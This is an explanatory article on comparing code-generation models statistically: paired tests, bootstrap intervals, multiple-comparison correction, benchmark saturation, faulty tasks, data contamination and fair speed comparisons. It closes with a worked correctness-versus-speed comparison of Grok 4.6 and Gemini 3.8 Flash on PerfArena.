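A score of 90% on 164 tasks has a 95% margin of error of 4.6 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 3,500 tasks.

Comparing two such intervals wastes information, because both models attempted the same tasks. A paired test uses only the tasks that exactly one of them solved. Suppose A alone solved 12 tasks and B alone solved 5. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 17 tasks. Seventeen fair coin tosses split 12 to 5 or more unevenly about 14% of the time (p = 0.14), so A's lead of 4.3 points is weak evidence. A split of 13 to 4 would just reach the usual 5%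 threshold.

The same lead would be stronger evidence, with p = 0.016, if A alone had solved 7 tasks and B alone had solved none. The test therefore requires results for each task, not only the two totals.

Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, ran six models on four benchmarks and counted how many models failed each task. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 2 HumanEval tasks and Qwen3-Coder failed 7. The published counts imply that Claude Sonnet 4 alone solved 6 tasks and Qwen3-Coder alone solved 1, which gives a p-value of 0.125. On 175 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, the same two models failed 54 and 73. The counts imply that Claude Sonnet 4 alone solved at most 31 of these and Qwen3-Coder alone at most 12, so the p-value is below 0.01. Claude Sonnet 4's lead is therefore statistically significant on LiveCodeBench but not on HumanEval.

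Scores also vary from one run to the next. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested small models on HumanEval, alone and in pipelines that run the code and pass back the errors. The best pipeline solved 106 tasks in a single run but averaged 98.2 over five runs. All four set-ups did better in the single run, by 5 to 8 tasks. One likely reason is that a search for the best pipeline favours those that scored well by chance, though this wouldn't explain the drop for a model working alone.

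Greedy decoding removes most of this variation, but it tests only one of the many programs a model might write. A better method is to sample several programs per task and compare the models' pass rates task by task. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026), which compared 15 models on code for quantum computers, shows how to do the statistics:

1. Draw tasks at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and recompute the scores many times. The spread gives a 95% interval.
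2. Take the difference between the two models on each task, and average these differences.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random, 10,000 times, and count how often the average is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.
4. Correct for the number of comparisons.

Correcting for multiple comparisons matters when there are many models. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and about four pairs would pass a 5% threshold by chance even if all the models were equal. With Holm's correction, the smallest of the 78 p-values must be below 0.05/78, or about 0.0006, the next below 0.05/77, and so on until one fails.

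*Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 97.6% on one set of tasks (interval 95.1–99.6) and Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 95.1% (92.5–97.5), a small gap compared with the uncertainty. On another set, they scored 58.1% and 28.3%, and the intervals are far apart.

Some benchmarks group models into tiers instead of ranking them individually. *CodeEval* (2026), which has 602 tasks, puts GPT-4.1 in its top tier with a score of 90.5%, plus or minus 2.1 points. Tiers discourage readers from making too much of a one-point lead, but their boundaries are arbitrary. *CodeEval*'s top tier starts above 88% and the next one ends at 87%, so models on either side of the boundary may not differ significantly.

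### Whether the benchmark still separates the models

To beat another model at the 5% significance level in a paired test, a model must solve at least six tasks that the other fails, and more if the other solves any that it fails. No rival can therefore significantly beat a model that fails five or fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 already failed that few on HumanEval in 2025.

Several reports show the best models scoring close to the maximum on the original benchmarks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, reports that the leading models score at least 95% on both HumanEval and MBPP, and attributes most of the remaining errors to faulty tasks. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports 97.4% for the best single model on the Python version of HumanEval, but only 86.2% on MBPP. The two papers may have used different versions of MBPP, which has versions with 974, 427, 399 and 378 tasks.

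Scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are further below 100%, at least for small models. In October 2026, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored 34.1% to 78.0% on HumanEval+ and 46.0% to 71.2% on MBPP+. The two middle-scoring models were two tasks apart on HumanEval+, and their order reversed on MBPP+. For larger models, LLM Stats lists only ten HumanEval+ scores, all reported by the models' developers. The highest is 92.9%, for Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning.

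Sharifloo and colleagues' counts show how many tasks still distinguish between strong models. A task that all six models solve, or that all six fail, cannot affect their ranking:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by all six | Solved by none | Solved by some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 113 | 1 | 50 (30%) |
| MBPP | 378 | 318 | 2 | 58 (15%) |
| LiveCodeBench, January–April 2025 | 175 | 43 | 35 | 97 (55%) |
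| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 14 | 76 | 58 (39%) |

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure saturation across 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can reach. If the top models are level but far from that ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model may pull ahead. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical error of that gap:

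R = gap / error, and index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means that the gap between two models' scores can't be distinguished from noise. The index was 0.7 or more for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Older benchmarks and those with fewer tasks tended to have a higher index.

The saturation index depends heavily on the number of tasks used to compute the error. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of a benchmark's number of tasks so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. LiveCodeBench has 1,000 tasks in their data, so they count about 32. The gap between its top five models is 3.9 points and the error is 7.6, so the index is 0.77, or "high" saturation. With all 1,000 tasks, the error would be about 1.4 points and the index almost zero. When this setting was changed, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order hardly changed. The index is therefore useful for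 ranking benchmarks by saturation, but a paired test is better for choosing between two models.

When a benchmark is saturated, researchers usually add a harder one. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) still reports HumanEval+ and MBPP+ scores but adds MHPP, a set of more difficult Python problems, to separate strong models. Researchers can also look at how a model solved the easy tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that transcripts of correctly solved tasks help predict results on harder ones.

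### Faulty tasks that cap the score

The highest possible score on a benchmark may be below 100%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined the 378-task version of MBPP+. On 28 tasks, every program that passed MBPP's original tests failed the added ones, whichever model had written it. If all 28 tasks are faulty, a model that writes correct programs can score at most 92.6%. On another 29 tasks, some programs passed the added tests but failed the original ones.

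The models may instead have made the same mistakes on some of the 28 tasks. In Sharifloo and colleagues' study, the best models solved 97.6% of the same 378 tasks, which would be impossible if all 28 were faulty. But Sharifloo and colleagues don't specify whether they ran the original tests or EvalPlus's, and using the original tests would explain the difference.

Faulty tasks can also favour the weaker model. Llama 3.3 70B failed more HumanEval and MBPP tasks than any of the other five models, but it failed the fewest on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult tasks that use software libraries (101, compared with 109 for Claude Sonnet 4). Sharifloo and colleagues found that Llama often did better because it followed the task literally. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4's code skipped two special addresses when looping through the addresses in a computer network, as network programmers normally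 do, but the tests required every address.

An evaluator can check for this by reading the tasks that only one of the two models solved. The example at the start of this section has 17 such tasks.

### Whether a model has seen the tasks

If a model has seen a task's solution in training, its score partly measures memory. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) searched two public collections of training data, the Pile and the Stack, for programs like the reference solutions in HumanEval and MBPP. It counted a solution as seen if the search found a perfect match in wording or structure. By this measure, the Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and 3.6% of MBPP's, and the Stack contained 18.9% and 20.8%, respectively.

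In one 2024 study, models did better on tasks whose solutions resembled programs in their training data. Removing those tasks narrowed the gap between models but did not change their order. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), however, reported that models ranked differently on contaminated and uncontaminated tasks. Both studies cover older models.

Estimates of contamination vary with the method. *MHPP* (2024), which introduced the harder Python problems, flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test tasks, about three times the highest figure above. Searching for matching solutions can overcount, because a function of two or three lines may have only one natural form. It can also miss reworded copies and translations into another language. The search requires access to the training data, which the leading companies keep private.

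Outsiders can instead ask a model to recite a task, as OpenAI did in its SWE-bench Verified audit, or use problems published after the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench is built for the second approach. It keeps adding problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder and records each one's release date. To compare two models, an evaluator picks problems published after both models' training data ends.

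Publication dates rule out memorised copies of the problems, but they leave other difficulties:

- The protection expires. Developers may have included the problems from early 2025 in the training data of models released since then.
- The number of usable problems is small. A model that solves 69% of 175 problems, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 7 points.
- New contest problems often need the same techniques as old ones, so practice on past contests still helps.
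- LiveCodeBench judges whether a program passes its tests, not how fast it is.

Keeping the tasks private is another option. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks saturate more slowly, but their sample included only four.

Efficiency benchmarks have the same problems because most reuse tasks from HumanEval, MBPP or LeetCode. Rua and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce a fast solution it has memorised, so PerfArena may overstate how efficient its code would be on new tasks. They did not measure the size of this effect. ENAMEL and EvalPerf both draw on HumanEval, so good results on both are not independent evidence.

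### Whether both models had the same conditions

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, lists published MBPP+ scores of 42.4, 51.4, 58.1 and 73.5 for the small model GPT-4o mini, each under a different prompting method. The much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored between 46.9 and 60.4 under three of the same methods. Comparing the two models' best scores would wrongly suggest that GPT-4o mini is the better model.

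Giving both models the same prompt helps, but the choice of prompt can still decide the result. In EvalPerf's 2024 tests, Liu and colleagues tried three prompts. These are the DPS results for two models, each averaged over the tasks that model solved:

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | DeepSeekCoder-6.7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| Request for a fast program | 90.5 | 86.3 |
| Request to think step by step and write a fast program | 91.5 | 81.8 |

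The small model scores higher with the plain prompt but lower with the other two. An evaluator should therefore use the prompt most like those people will use with the models, or try several and report all the scores.

Sampling settings are harder to match. Rua and colleagues wanted to run PerfArena's 13 models at temperature 0, which makes the output nearly the same each time, but only 2 models ran that way. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models accept only their default temperature, and two other companies' systems ignored the setting. When the settings can't match, it is best to sample several programs from each model at its default.

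The software that extracts the program from a model's answer can also favour one model. PerfArena takes the first code block marked with the right language. If there is none, it takes the first code block of any kind, and if there are no code blocks, the whole answer. Rua and colleagues read rejected programs and found 21 faults in how their software extracted code and compared outputs, which they fixed. A few such faults could reverse a ranking on a benchmark where good models fail about a dozen tasks.

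Many models now reason at length before they answer, and some use far more computation than others. With the same prompt, the models tested in PerfArena used between 307 and 6,494 tokens per correct LeetCode program. An evaluator can run each model at its default setting, which is what most users get, or give every model the same computation budget. Either is fair if the report states which method was used and how much computation each model used.

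### Comparing speed on the common set

A fair speed comparison between two models uses only the common set, the tasks that both solved. Otherwise a model can look fast because it solved only easy tasks, as StarCoder2-15B did when it topped EffiBench's efficiency ranking with about seven solved problems.

Comparing speed only on the tasks that both models solve also introduces a bias. Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 tasks, model B solves 50, and both solve 48. The 32 tasks that only A solved are probably harder, and the choice of algorithm may matter most on them. If B's programs are 20% faster on the 48 shared tasks, B has a real advantage on easy tasks, but this isn't evidence that B is better at writing fast code in general. The evaluator should therefore report both models' pass@1 and the number of shared tasks next to the speed result.

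With more than two models, each pair has a different set of tasks that both solved. Model A can then be faster than model B, B faster than C, and C faster than A. Using only the tasks that every model solved avoids this but leaves fewer and easier tasks.

### A worked comparison

Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rank in opposite orders for correctness and speed on PerfArena's LeetCode problems. Each model made 693 attempts, one for each of 99 problems in seven languages:

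| | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 682 (98.4%) | 664 (95.8%) |
| Speed win probability | 39% | 51% |
| Run time compared with the fastest program by any model | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Cost per correct program, in US cents | 1.6 | 0.49 |

Grok 4.6 failed 11 attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 29. A paired test gives a p of 0.006 in the case least favourable to Grok 4.6, where the two models never failed the same attempt. But the attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails a problem in one language is more likely to fail it in another. Grok 4.6's lead in correctness is therefore probably real, but less certain than a p of 0.006 would normally mean. A better test would resample whole problems, as Rua and colleagues did for speed.

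The two models had 40 failures between them, so both solved at least 653 of the 693 tasks. The speed comparison therefore has only a small bias towards easy tasks. Grok 4.6's programs take roughly 40% longer to run (2.72 / 1.94 = 1.40). The 12-point gap in win probability is probably significant too, since GPT-6 Astra's 8-point lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5 was significant.

Grok 4.6 ranks higher for correctness, which makes it the better choice for programs that run once or that nobody will test properly. About 16 of every 1,000 programs it writes would be wrong, compared with about 42 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks higher for speed, which makes it the better choice for programs that run many times and have good tests. The tests would catch most of the extra failures, and a second attempt is cheap because the model costs less than a third as much per correct program as Grok 4.6.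 The case for Gemini 3.8 Flash is weakest in Python, where it ranks tenth for speed and Grok 4.6 ranks eleventh or lower.

Only the speed ranking was the same on PerfArena's ten larger programs, where Gemini 3.8 Flash had a win probability on speed of 57% against Grok 4.6's 45%. Gemini 3.8 Flash also solved 65 of the 70 tasks and Grok 4.6 solved 63, but that difference could easily be chance.
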